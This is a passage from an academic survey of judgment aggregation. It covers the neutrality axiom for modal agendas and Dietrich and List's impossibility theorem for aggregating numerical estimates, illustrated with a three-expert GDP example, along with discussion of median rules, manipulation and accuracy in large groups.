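Nagai and Ono's result depends on the neutrality axiom. Without it, a group could use the rule of accepting a proposition only if every voter does. This rule satisfies independence, respects unanimity and has no dictator. Its judgments are always consistent, because they match a situation in which p is true in exactly those worlds where all the voters think it is. The modal agenda is therefore more like the conjunction agenda than the preference agenda. On rankings, independence and unanimity preservation already force a group to treat xPy and yPx alike, whereas Nagai and Ono have to assume this symmetry.

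Sequential majority voting also remains a practical alternative here. The group can tell whether earlier decisions settle the next proposition just by checking which stretches cover which others, and a computer can do this quickly.

### Judgments with many possible values

Many groups have to estimate quantities instead of answering yes or no. *Aggregation of Votes with Multiple Positions on Each Issue* (2015) had already allowed more than two positions on each issue, and asked which sets of permitted combinations have a non-dictatorial rule that decides each issue separately. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, allow any set of values, including all real numbers. In their example, three experts estimate a country's productivity per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two:

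| | Productivity (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | about 3,016 |

Each expert's judgments are consistent, but the group's are not. The median productivity and median number of workers imply a GDP of 2,756 billion, while the averages imply 3,090 billion.

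Minimal inconsistent sets carry over to this setting. They are now inconsistent assignments of values to some of the issues that become consistent when any one issue is left out. If one of them involves more than two issues, Dietrich and List prove that no rule can accept every consistent profile and always return a consistent result while also satisfying these four axioms:

- The rule treats all individuals alike.
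- When the group splits into two camps, each united behind one set of estimates, which camp wins does not depend on what the estimates are.
- The result on each issue depends only on the estimates for that issue.
- The result stays the same if someone adopts it as their own view.

The last axiom is set monotonicity, which the Borda rule violates on rankings and averaging also violates. If half the group says 10 and half says 20, the average is 15, but if someone who said 10 switches to 15, the average rises.

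The theorem has no counterpart to path-connectedness or even-number negation because its stronger axioms exclude the rules that those properties would otherwise have to exclude. On the conjunction agenda, the unanimity-threshold rule favours voters who reject everything, which violates the second axiom. On the "if and only if" agenda, the parity rule violates the last axiom. When three voters each accept a different one of p, q and r, the rule accepts all three. If the voter who accepted only p then switches to accepting all three, the group accepts only p. The drawback of this generality is that the theorem does not identify which rules survive when a group gives up one of the axioms.

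The link between independence and strategic voting also still holds in part. If values are ordered from low to high, a rule that nobody can manipulate must satisfy the last two axioms. Taking the median on each issue is one such rule, since a false estimate can never move the median towards the value a person really believes. However, the medians can contradict each other, as the GDP example shows.

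In large groups, accuracy can remove this problem. Suppose the individuals judge independently and are equally reliable. Suppose also that, on every issue, each has less than a 50% chance of overestimating the true value and less than a 50% chance of underestimating it. Dietrich and List prove that the medians then approach the true values as the group grows, so the chance of an inconsistency approaches zero. The accuracy condition must hold for every issue, including those that depend on others. The judges in the earlier example, who are right about each of p and q 60% of the time, do not meet it for "p and q".
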